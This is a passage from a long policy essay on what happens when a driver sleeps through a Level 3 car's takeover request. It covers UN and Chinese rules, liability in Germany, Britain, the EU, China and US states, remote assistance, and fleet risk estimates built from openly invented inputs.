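Remote staff would be more useful after the stop. They could talk to the driver over the car's speakers, which might wake someone who had slept through the alarms, and warn them not to open the door into traffic. They could also ask the road operator to close the lane. According to Kröger and Brettin, the rules require the car to provide a view of its interior and surroundings if a remote operator is part of the safety concept. The interior view could help the operator tell a sleeping driver from one who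 needs an ambulance.

Moving the car is harder. Under the UN rules for lane-keeping systems, the system is already off by then, so a remote worker would have no active system to advise. To let remote staff move the car, a maker would need a system with different rules for restarting. If that system worked like Waymo's creeping tool, which moves the car at 2 mph, a car in the lane next to the shoulder would take about 22 seconds to cover 20 metres and clear the lane. A car in the middle lane would also have to cross another lane of fast traffic at that speed.

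The condition proposed by Brettin and colleagues also limits what a maker can gain from remote staff. A car that meets it does not need them to stay safe when the driver is asleep, and a maker should not rely on them to make up for a car that fails it.

Such a service would need few staff most of the time. Suppose a million private cars each spend 230 hours a year in eyes-off mode, issue one unplanned request per 100 hours, and get no response from the driver once in 1,000 requests. That makes about ten unanswered requests each working day, or just over three hours' work if each takes 20 minutes. Five people on duty would seem more than enough. But if fog took 50,000 of the cars out of their operating domain during one rush hour, about 50 drivers would fail to respond at nearly the same time, and the last of their cars would wait about three hours for one of the five workers.

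## What must the maker prove, and who is responsible when nobody takes over?

Remote staff can do little for a sleeping driver before the car stops, so the outcome depends on what the maker has built into the car. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two texts on what makers of automated driving systems must prove, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, do not determine who pays after a crash, which remains a matter for national law.

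### Two texts that do not yet bind anyone

There are two largely similar texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals of new vehicle types. Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

When the forum voted, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. Regulation 185 will take until at least about 30 January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and they have six months to object. It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of them do.

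The vote established Regulation 26, but each country must still write it into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that in Canada, the provinces and territories will deal with liability, insurance and driver licensing.

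NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans chapters on remote assistance and on how a car should behave after a crash. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027, so binding American rules on the stop are probably not coming soon.

### An argument instead of a test

UN Regulation 157 sets figures that makers of motorway systems must meet, such as the ten-second wait before the car begins to stop. The new rules set few such figures. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained, at a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on pass-or-fail tests.

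A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". The system must not cause a collision and must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid, but the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without criteria for measuring it. It also wants independent experts to check each safety case, so that safety claims don't rest on the maker's word alone.

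For the stop, the maker must describe how the system responds to failures, including any fallback and any duplicate equipment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the June amendments. An annex includes a braking threshold of 4 m/s² for the stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. This matches the limit that cars aim to stay within under Regulation 157.

A convincing safety case for the sleeping driver should estimate how often the car will stop in a live lane, how often it will reach a shoulder when one is available, and how long it will stay stopped. The first figure is hard to establish before sale. To show with 95% confidence that lane stops occur less than once per 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours of driving without one. A hundred test cars running eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 18 months to log those hours. The test drivers would also be awake, so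 the test would provide very little evidence about sleeping drivers.

Ten thousand customers, each using the system for 230 hours a year, would cover the same 300,000 hours in seven weeks. Much of the proof can therefore come only after the car is on sale, and its value depends on what the maker must report.

### When the user does not respond

The new rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which rely on a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which do not. If that user is absent or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. "Mitigated risk condition" is the new UN name for a minimal risk condition.

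The adopted text may be less explicit than that. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require an ADSF-1 car to stop itself if there is too little time for a handover or the handover cannot be completed. Another would make the car abandon the handover and stop if the user is still not properly engaged when the time runs out.

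The group describes the first change as a clarification, so other clauses may already imply the duty. But an unanswered request is the central problem of Level 3, and a maker should not have to infer what the car must do when it happens.

The same group wants warnings to grow stronger if the user does not react, and films or games on the car's own screens to stop automatically. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must already do both. If Regulation 185 has no equivalent, a maker could give a sleeping driver a weaker alarm under the newer rules, provided the approval authority accepted its safety case.

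An ADSF-2 car has nobody with a duty to respond to an alert. In April 2026, SAE International objected to draft guidance that implied a lower standard for such cars. According to SAE's paper, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), cars with and without someone who has that duty must both aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. Experts then recommended omitting another passage on how the two kinds might differ, because they had not fully explored the question.

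### A bad place to stop, and no duty to report it

The new rules do not specify where the car must stop. In examples from the July draft of the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the car might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Some of these places are much more dangerous than others, but the draft does not rank them.

Makers must report when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. But SAE International noted in another April paper that they do not have to report a car that reaches one in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define "unsafe place". They also do not have to report conflicts with other traffic during the stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

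The July revision of the guidance did not close this gap. It counts a car as having failed if it does not reach a safe state in the way its maker's safety case describes, and it removes the provisions on the choice of stopping place. If a collision happens before the car has moved away, the stopping place may have contributed to it. The drafters postponed that situation to the next phase of work, so the revision does not settle the case of the sleeping driver whose car is hit in a live lane.

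The regulator might still learn of the crash another way. The draft rules include prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on trends. However, a British paper from September lists reporting and data recording after the stop among its open questions. Even if makers report every such crash, regulators may not learn of the hundreds of lane stops that ended without one, and they need to count those stops to estimate the risk per stop.

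Consumer Reports proposes fuller reporting in the United States. Makers would state in each crash report whether the system had left its operational design domain, issued a takeover request, begun a stop or used remote help. They would also report the distance driven with the system on. This information would be easy to report because the car's computer already has it, and it would let a regulator calculate crash rates.

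The working party on automated vehicles has sent the draft guidance on for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Proposed amendments to the rules themselves are due by the end of October 2027, with a final milestone a year later.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific. If the user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must try to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

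| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 185 | China's GB 44721:2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the car stop? | Wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances | In a safe location, which the text does not define | At the roadside, or in its lane after a severe failure |
| Must it be able to change lanes? | Only if it can exceed 60 km/h | Not specified | Yes |
| When does it apply? | Since January 2021 | From about 30 January 2027 at the earliest | New types from 1 July 2027, all types a year later |

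The Chinese rule best fits the case of a sleeping driver, because nothing on the car is broken. Under the rule, a car with working equipment should aim for the roadside, but the word "aim" gives the maker a defence if the next lane was full. The UN approach has the advantage of covering vehicles and roads that nobody has designed for yet. The UN rules could keep that flexibility and still require makers to report every stop in a live lane.

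### Asleep, stopped in a live lane and hit

Suppose the car stops in the middle lane with its hazard lights on, and the driver of a following car hits it and is injured. An insurer will usually pay first. The legal questions are then who bears the cost in the end and whether the sleeper has committed an offence. In each of these places, the injured driver may also share the blame for failing to stop for a visible obstacle.

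| | Who is likely to pay first | Position of the person asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The insurer of the car's keeper | Probably at fault, as the legal driver |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer | Loses immunity from driving offences when the transition period ends |
| EU, fully automated car | An insurer, under national law | A passenger, free to sleep |
| China, Level 3 pilot | An insurer, then the company using the car | May have to reimburse that company if at fault |
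| United States | Varies by state | Varies by state, with fault often shared |

**Germany** keeps the user responsible as a driver. Its Road Traffic Act lets users turn their attention away from traffic while an approved system drives, but they must stay ready to take over, so they may not fall asleep. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended.

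The injured person does not need to prove this. The keeper, normally the owner, is liable without fault for harm from the car's operation, and a car standing in traffic can still count as in operation. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. For death or injury caused by an automated function, Germany doubled the ceiling on such claims to €10 million. The insurer can then pursue the maker, but must show that the car was defective.

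**Great Britain** takes the opposite position. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the seat a user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. In the report that led to the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that this person does not need to monitor the road. They also wanted any request to take over to give a clear signal to more than one sense and leave the person enough time to understand the situation.

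The protection ends with the transition period, even if the user has not taken control. If that period were the ten seconds in Regulation 157, a sleeping user would become open to prosecution just as the car began its stop. The user might then have to answer for where the car stopped, even though the system chose the lane. A user who had fallen ill without warning would have a much better defence than one who had dozed off.

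The maker can still be held responsible. To be authorised, the car must deal safely with a user who fails to take over. If it does not, the company responsible for its driving can face sanctions. The injured person claims from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

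**The European Union** sets approval rules for cars that need no fallback user in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. Nobody in such a car has a duty to take over, so a claim after a crash falls on the keeper or operator under national law, and possibly on the maker.

Claims against makers should become somewhat easier. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A victim in the German case could also rely on it. Without the maker's data, an outsider can hardly tell whether the car could have reached the shoulder.

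**China** cleared its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use by designated companies. Under the pilot rules, the company using the car pays whatever insurance does not cover, and can then recover the money from a maker or user who was at fault. Once GB 44721:2026 applies, an injured person will be able to use it as a benchmark for what the car should have done. For example, a car with no faults that stopped in the middle lane when it could have reached a free shoulder would probably not comply.

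**The American states** differ. Florida treats the automated system as the car's operator while it is engaged, even if a person is in the car. But if the system switches itself off after the stop, as Regulation 157 requires elsewhere, it would no longer be engaged when another car hit the stopped one from behind, and the only person inside would be asleep. A court could reasonably trace the crash to the choice of stopping place, but the statute does not settle the point. In a civil case, a jury might divide the blame between the sleeper, the maker and the driver behind.

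"The maker" may be several companies. The British government and its vehicle approval agency are exploring whether suppliers could obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. Their October paper lists unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If the supplier's software directed the car to the shoulder and the carmaker's steering could not get it there, each company would have a reason to blame the other.

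### What remote staff owe the people on the road

Germany has the clearest duties for remote staff. Its 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a human "technical supervisor" for each one. The law defines a "minimal risk condition" as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on. When the car puts itself into this condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take the measures needed to make the traffic safe. A supervisor who left a stopped car's call unanswered for ten minutes would struggle to show that they had met this duty.

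Since July 2026, California has required driverless cars to have a voice link through which emergency responders can speak to a remote operator. Police can also send the maker a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine.

The UN rules do not yet specify what a car must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive. A British paper from October 2026 distinguishes four activities: switching a feature off remotely, managing a fleet, giving the system information, and driving the car. It suggests agreeing on definitions first, with requirements for missing remote help possibly coming later. After the San Francisco power cut, those requirements seem more urgent than the definitions, and Aurora's rule for its lorries could serve as a model.

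### Immunity for the user or a duty to respond

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, opposes shifting responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It also warns against underestimating the demands on people expected to supervise such systems. Consumer Reports likewise wants regulators to assess the system as a driver. The case for giving users immunity is that the maker invited them to look away, knows that some will fall asleep, and alone can decide how the car behaves when they do.

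Those who favour a continuing duty can answer that the user accepted it in exchange for the free time. If sleeping had no legal consequences, more people would do it deliberately, and more cars would stop in live lanes. Although a sleeping driver cannot respond to a legal threat, a tired driver can respond beforehand by not switching the system on.

The two arguments concern different decisions, and each is sound within its scope, so the law need not choose between them. For example, suppose ten drivers a day sleep through a request to take over, and half of their cars stop in a live lane.

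| Change | Stops in a live lane per day |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Penalties halve the number of sleepers | 2.5 |
| Better cars reach the shoulder nine times in ten | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 |

The user should answer for failing to stay ready, and the maker for how and where the car stops. If the shoulder was free and a competent system could have reached it, the maker should bear most of the cost of the crash, even if the user was asleep. If there was no shoulder and every lane was full, the sleeping user's share should be larger, because an alert driver could have driven on. A user who had a stroke should bear none of the blame, though the car must still make the same stop.

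A harsh duty could also be dangerous if it encourages people who have just woken to grab the wheel before they understand the road. Canada, ETSC and their partners propose that the car hand over control gradually, and only to someone who is in position, looking at the road and responding appropriately. The car could take control back if the handover was going wrong. The law would then need a rule for the few seconds of the handover, because the user is not fully in control while the car is still correcting their steering.

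## Does a system that rarely needs a human still need a fallback without one?

At motorway speed, even a system that rarely needs a human needs a fallback that works without one. Penalties will deter some tired drivers from switching the system on, but any large fleet will still include people who are asleep or ill when their cars issue a takeover request. It is harder to say how good this fallback has to be, because that depends mainly on how often the car stops in a live lane and how fast the traffic behind it is moving.

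The case against relying on a human has five steps:

1. An automated car with limits will issue takeover requests.
2. Some of those requests will go unanswered.
3. At speed, an uncontrolled or badly placed stop is dangerous, and a large fleet would make too many of them to accept.
4. The car must therefore perform the fallback itself.
5. A car that can do this throughout its operational design domain is in effect Level 4.

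If every step of the argument holds, a design that depends on the human is unsafe.

### Requests that nobody answers

A private car that drives itself only on motorways needs a human to take over at the end of almost every trip, when it leaves the motorway, however rare its unplanned requests are. A robotaxi can avoid this by starting and finishing every trip inside its operational design domain. If a million of these private cars make 400 million trips a year, and the driver is asleep at the exit on one trip in 10,000, then 40,000 requests a year go unanswered, even if the cars never meet an unplanned limit.

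Google had early evidence for the second step. In 2013 it filmed employees in cars that drove themselves at up to 56 mph (90 km/h) but required them to take over in difficult situations. Some napped, put on makeup or used their phones, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). A couple of days after the napping incident, Google decided to work only on cars that did not need human intervention.

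John Krafcik, who by 2017 was running the renamed project, Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that people found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of the situation. The videos show that people napped, but not how often. Waymo also had a commercial reason to publicise them, since it was promoting cars without drivers. But Arab News reports that the company had seen motorway driving as a quick way to get to market, so the decision also had a commercial drawback.

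Krafcik's more recent objection, unlike his 2017 one, is about value. In early 2026, as a board member of the electric-car maker Rivian, he told Reuters that carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze", TimesLIVE reported. His remark adds no evidence about safety.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, points out that a car may need its driver without issuing a request. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he doubts that users will notice all the "evident" vehicle failures that J3016 leaves to them. He has seen people who were supposed to be watching the road drive on with a completely flat tyre. He expects that if a wheel came off in fast, dense traffic, the car would hit a neighbouring vehicle before someone absorbed in a film could react.

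Koopman argues that a Level 3 car that meets only the minimum in J3016 is unlikely to be safe. He describes three ways to improve on that minimum: effective driver monitoring, a domain where stopping in the lane poses little enough risk, or a Level 4 system.

Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful, given how much a Level 3 system already has to do before a human takes over.

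### A million cars for a year

Whether the third step holds depends on how many bad stops a fleet would make and how many would end in a crash. No carmaker has published the figures needed to calculate this, so every input in this table is invented. The table counts only unplanned requests.

| Stage | Invented input | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off driving | 1 million cars, 200 hours each | 200 million hours |
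| Takeover requests | One per 10 hours | 20 million |
| Unanswered requests | 1% of requests | 200,000 |
| Stops in a live lane | 10% of unanswered requests | 20,000 |
| Collisions with the stopped car | 1% of stops in a live lane | 200 |

The result is one collision per million hours. An owner who drives 200 eyes-off hours a year would have one every 5,000 years on average and could reasonably ignore the risk, but the maker would see about four a week across its fleet.

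For comparison, English motorways with a hard shoulder had 1.35 people killed or seriously injured per hundred million vehicle miles in 2020 to 2024. At an assumed average speed of 60 mph (97 km/h), that is about 0.8 per million hours from all causes, of which collisions with stopped vehicles accounted for about 0.06.

If all 200 collisions in the example injured someone, and were as severe as English collisions with stopped vehicles, they would kill or seriously injure about 120 people a year, or 0.6 per million hours. The stops would then cause nearly three-quarters as much harm as all crashes on those motorways do now. Even if the system prevented half of today's crashes while it was driving, the roads would be more dangerous than they are now.

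The 1% invented for the example is probably too high. The English radar data had roughly one injury collision per 900 to 1,600 detected stops, or about 0.1%. At that rate, the example would produce 20 collisions a year. The harm from the stops would be about 0.06 per million hours, the same as from stopped vehicles today, and a system that prevented half of other crashes would clearly save lives.

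The human figure is also an imperfect baseline because it includes old cars, drunk drivers and bad weather, whereas an eyes-off system runs in new cars and in conditions its maker has chosen. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe like-for-like comparison as one difficulty with using "safer than a human driver" as a test. They also warn that a technology can reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people. An eyes-off car could do this because its driver gains free time, while people in the cars behind share the risk when it stops in its lane.

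### Which input matters most

The estimate is a product, so a tenfold change in any input changes the result tenfold. Some inputs could plausibly vary more than others. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Favourable value | Collisions a year | Unfavourable value | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Requests | One per 1,000 hours | 2 | One per hour | 2,000 |
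| Unanswered | 0.1% | 20 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Stops in a live lane | 1% | 20 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Hit by another vehicle | 0.1% | 20 | 3% | 600 |

More hours per car mean more collisions but leave the rate per hour at one in a million. The fleet has one collision in 500 years if the other four inputs all take their favourable values, and 300,000 a year if they all take their unfavourable ones. The example therefore can't predict how many collisions a real fleet would have, but it shows what a maker would have to measure.

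Of these inputs, the maker has the most control over the share of stops in a live lane. A car that can only brake in its lane makes 100% of its stops there, while one that can change lanes and find a shoulder might get close to 1%. This difference does not depend on how alert the driver is or how carefully others drive. The maker can also reduce the number of takeover requests by building a better system.

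### When several things go wrong together

Multiplying average rates gives the right answer only if the causes are unrelated, but several are likely to coincide. At night, drivers are more likely to sleep through a takeover request, and other drivers are more likely to hit a stopped car because they see it later. The next example keeps the average rates from the original estimate but splits them between day and night.

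| Invented figures | Day | Night | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Unanswered | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Chance that another vehicle hits a car in a live lane | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Collisions a year | 45 | 605 | 650 |

The averages are unchanged, yet the fleet has 650 collisions instead of 200, and 93% of the 650 happen at night. On a real road, lighter traffic at night would offset some of the increase.

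A maker can avoid the error by measuring each rate among the cases that reached the stage before it. In the example, other vehicles hit 3.25% of the cars that stopped in a live lane, and using that figure gives 650. The error comes from combining rates from separate studies, such as one on how often alert volunteers respond in a simulator and another on how often daytime traffic hits a broken-down car.

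Weather can cause a larger error, because it affects many cars at once. Suppose a storm takes 100,000 of the cars out of their operational design domain in one evening. That is 0.5% of the year's requests, and at the average rates it would lead to one collision. But if spray hides the lane edges, half of the unanswered requests might end with the car stopped in a live lane instead of a tenth, and other vehicles might hit 10% of those stopped cars instead of 1%. The storm would cause 50 collisions, a quarter of the original estimate for the whole year. Traffic officers could not quickly protect 500 stopped cars, just as Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with calls during the San Francisco power cut.

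A fault such as a failed side sensor can both trigger the takeover request and make the stop go wrong, whereas a car whose driver is asleep usually has everything working. The 10% in the estimate therefore covers two different groups, and a maker that tested only cars without faults would get too low a figure for the faulty ones.

### Why companies still want a human in reserve

Carmakers planning eyes-off systems emphasise the time drivers will get back. Doug Field, the head of Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, told Reuters that Ford could start saving people time immediately and affordably. In CleanTechnica's *Ford’s $30,000 Midsize Electric Pickup Truck Will Offer Level 3 Autonomy* (2026), he says the feature should be for "the many, not just a privileged few". Claims Journal (2026) reports that it will work on certain highways.

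In Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025), Sterling Anderson, chief product officer of General Motors, also mentions catching up on work or watching television. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that after the Escalade IQ, the company intends to offer the system on its full-size petrol SUVs and light pickups and then on crossovers, but has given no date. If Ford and General Motors succeed, a fleet of a million cars becomes realistic. A fleet that large could realistically have collisions every week, even at a rate too low for an individual owner to notice.

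General Motors' head of autonomous vehicle strategy, Tyson Becker, also describes its technology as so safe that drivers can look away and watch a film (Associated Press, *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’*, 2026). The company cites its combination of lidar, radar and cameras, its simulation of rare hazards, and more than 700 million miles driven with its hands-free system, Super Cruise, without a reported crash attributed to the system. But Super Cruise drivers have to watch the road, so those miles are weak evidence about what happens when nobody responds. GM (2025) did not explain in its announcement what the eyes-off car will do in that case.

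The American regulator, NHTSA, had raised the question with General Motors nine years earlier. Super Cruise could bring the car slowly to a stop if the driver did not respond, and the company had asked whether the hazard lights could then come on automatically. NHTSA agreed to the lights but urged General Motors to ensure that the stop itself did not "pose an unreasonable risk to safety", according to Fortune (2016).

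Mercedes-Benz says in *DRIVE PILOT* (2022) that if the driver can't take over, for example in a medical emergency, the car makes an emergency stop that poses no risk to the traffic behind. The claim of no risk is exaggerated but not absurd at up to 60 km/h in a traffic jam, which was the system's speed limit at the time. It would be much harder to defend at 130 km/h, which Mercedes-Benz now wants a later version to reach.

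Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, sells an eyes-off system, Chauffeur, for speeds of up to 130 km/h. But in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), its chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, call an emergency stop in the lane "not safe". They want every eyes-off car to stop on the shoulder if the driver does not take over. The driver would still be useful at a standstill, for instance when a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

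Those requirements amount to accepting the first four steps of the argument. But Mobileye's *Hands-off/eyes-off autonomy and what it means for automakers* (2025) recommends Level 3 partly because it avoids the full complexity and cost of Level 4, and says the driver must remain available to take over. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a car that can always reach the shoulder unaided already has much of what makes Level 4 expensive, as the six-carmaker project found when it compared the sensors for each level.

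The parts supplier Continental also accepts that the car needs its own fallback. It reasons that ordinary safety systems can switch themselves off after a fault because the driver is ready to brake and steer, but a driver who is allowed to do other things can't take over in a fraction of a second. Continental offers a separate control unit that can stop the car if the main automation fails. Mobileye and Continental would both profit from selling the extra equipment, but their reasoning is still sound.

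None of these companies defends a car that switches off when the driver fails to respond. Such a car would be worse than one that stops itself, because the driver is equally likely to respond in either, but only the car that stops itself is under control if the driver doesn't. The dispute is about where the car may stop.

### Is a stop in the lane mild enough in a traffic jam?

A simple stop is easiest to justify for systems that work only in slow traffic. Compared with 130 km/h, drivers behind who are travelling at 60 km/h need about 30% of the distance to stop, and a car that hits the stopped one without braking has about a fifth of the kinetic energy.

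Koopman accepts that such a design might be safe enough if it meets three conditions. The car must always be able to stop at least in its own lane, its operational design domain must be one where such a stop is acceptably safe, and it must detect and respond automatically to every vehicle failure that matters for driving. The last condition is demanding because the car cannot rely on the driver to notice a problem such as a flat tyre.

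In the fleet example, a jam system that always stopped in its lane would make 200,000 lane stops a year instead of 20,000. If slow traffic reduced the chance of a collision per stop from 1% to 0.1%, there would still be 200 collisions a year, although most would be far less severe. Jams that clear would increase both the number of stops, because the system would make more takeover requests, and the chance of a collision, because traffic behind a stopped car would be moving faster.

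Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also object that a system without all-round sensors can't safely swerve when another car cuts in dangerously, even if it is limited to 40 mph and may be able to brake for anything in its lane. They consider this inability to swerve a design flaw, however rarely such cut-ins happen.

The reply seems right for a car that stays in slow traffic until it has stopped and somebody has woken the driver. But carmakers now plan to sell eyes-off driving at highway speeds, partly because too few people wanted the slower kind, and the reply applies much less to those systems.

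### Can driver monitoring prevent the problem?

A camera could detect that a driver is becoming drowsy and end eyes-off driving before they fall asleep. If this prevented nine out of ten unanswered requests, the fleet estimate would fall from 200 collisions to 20, the same reduction as if nine out of ten cars that would have stopped in a lane reached the shoulder instead. Detecting drowsiness early would also help at motorway exits.

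However, the car ends eyes-off driving by issuing a takeover request. The driver can still respond if the camera detects drowsiness early, but if it detects sleep, the car only issues the request to a sleeping person sooner. Koopman adds that monitoring becomes harder as the driver has less to do. At Level 2, a car can check whether the driver is watching the road, but at Level 3 it has to judge whether someone who is reading, as Level 3 allows, could drive within seconds.

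False alarms would also be a problem. A camera that wrongly classified a driver as drowsy once every ten hours would double the number of requests in the example and irritate the most alert drivers.

Even late detection is useful. A car that detects a sleeping driver 20 km before its next known limit has time to choose a service area or a wide refuge, if it can drive there and park by itself, instead of stopping wherever it is when the lane markings disappear. Monitoring therefore makes the car's own fallback safer and less frequent, but cannot fully replace it, because a driver may have a stroke with no warning a camera could detect.

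### The driver as an added layer

Another reply is that the car must be able to stop itself but should keep the human as well. This is the most persuasive defence of the design, because even a well-placed stop carries some risk, and a person who takes over avoids it. If nobody in the fleet example ever responded, the cars would make 20 million stops a year instead of 200,000. With the same share of stops in live lanes and the same chance of a collision, there would be 20,000 collisions a year instead of 200.

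A responsive driver is therefore very valuable. But the fleet estimate leaves out crashes caused by bad takeovers. Drivers in the example answer 19.8 million requests a year. If one in 100,000 of those takeovers led to a crash, that would add 198 crashes a year, about as many as the stops cause. Since people usually touch the controls well before they understand the traffic situation, the risk of a bad takeover deserves as much attention as the risk that the driver is asleep.

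A car with a good fallback of its own can reduce both kinds of crash. It can slow down before handing over to someone who has just looked up from a laptop, or stop first, as Mobileye suggests for situations that are confusing but not dangerous. On this view, keeping a human available is defensible, but the car must not depend on one.

### Does rarity make a poor stop acceptable?

If the car rarely stops itself, the stop may only have to be good enough. With one request per 1,000 hours instead of one per ten, the fleet would have two collisions a year, or one per 100 million hours, far below the current rate of deaths and serious injuries on English motorways.

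Drivers would get less practice with rarer requests, but that probably wouldn't cancel the benefit. Even if they failed to answer 10% of requests instead of 1%, the fleet would have 20 collisions a year, a tenth of the original estimate. A maker can also measure its request rate fairly easily on test roads. The share of customers who sleep through a request is much harder to measure before the car goes on sale, and a good average still wouldn't show what happens in the storm.

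In principle, Mobileye does not accept rarity as an excuse for errors. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say an eyes-off system should have no error that recurs whenever the same emergency arises within its domain, and they criticise makers for "trying to hide behind statistics". Mobileye's later framework for fully autonomous driving asks that a system fail no more often than human drivers and pose no unreasonable risk, and that its developer be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

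A strict ban on recurring errors would be impossible to meet. A car that breaks an axle on a bridge without a shoulder will stop in the lane every time, whatever its software, so its maker can fairly argue that such cases are rare. The ban makes more sense for a car that always stops in the lane, even beside a free shoulder, because its maker saved money on side sensors. Rarity is a poor defence here, because the maker knows this will happen and could have prevented it, and the person injured in the following car gets no benefit from the saving.

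### How close this comes to Level 4

Koopman considers a Level 3 car that always reaches a minimal risk condition, whatever goes wrong, to be a Level 4 car by definition. Whether a car always does so depends on which stops count. The stricter definition in Smith's essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society excludes a stop in the lane if a working system could have reached the shoulder beside it.

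Under his definition, a developer that calls its system Level 4 rather than Level 3 promises that the car will reliably get out of traffic where possible. The argument therefore leads to something slightly short of Level 4. If cars got out of the lane after 99% of unanswered requests, the fleet in the example would have 20 collisions a year. That might be acceptable, but the maker could not promise that a car would get out of the lane every time.

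Smith also distinguishes the level a maker aims for from the level at which a feature functions, and says the difference matters legally. A maker whose car can nearly always operate without human help may still prefer to call it Level 3, because that label preserves the driver's duty to respond. For someone asleep at 130 km/h, the car's ability to reach the shoulder matters far more than its label.

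Calling the car Level 4 would not make it safe either. Koopman imagines a car that pulls over every kilometre and waits for a driver to get it back up to speed. It would qualify as Level 4, but if its owner were asleep, it would spend much of the night stopped in the breakdown lane.
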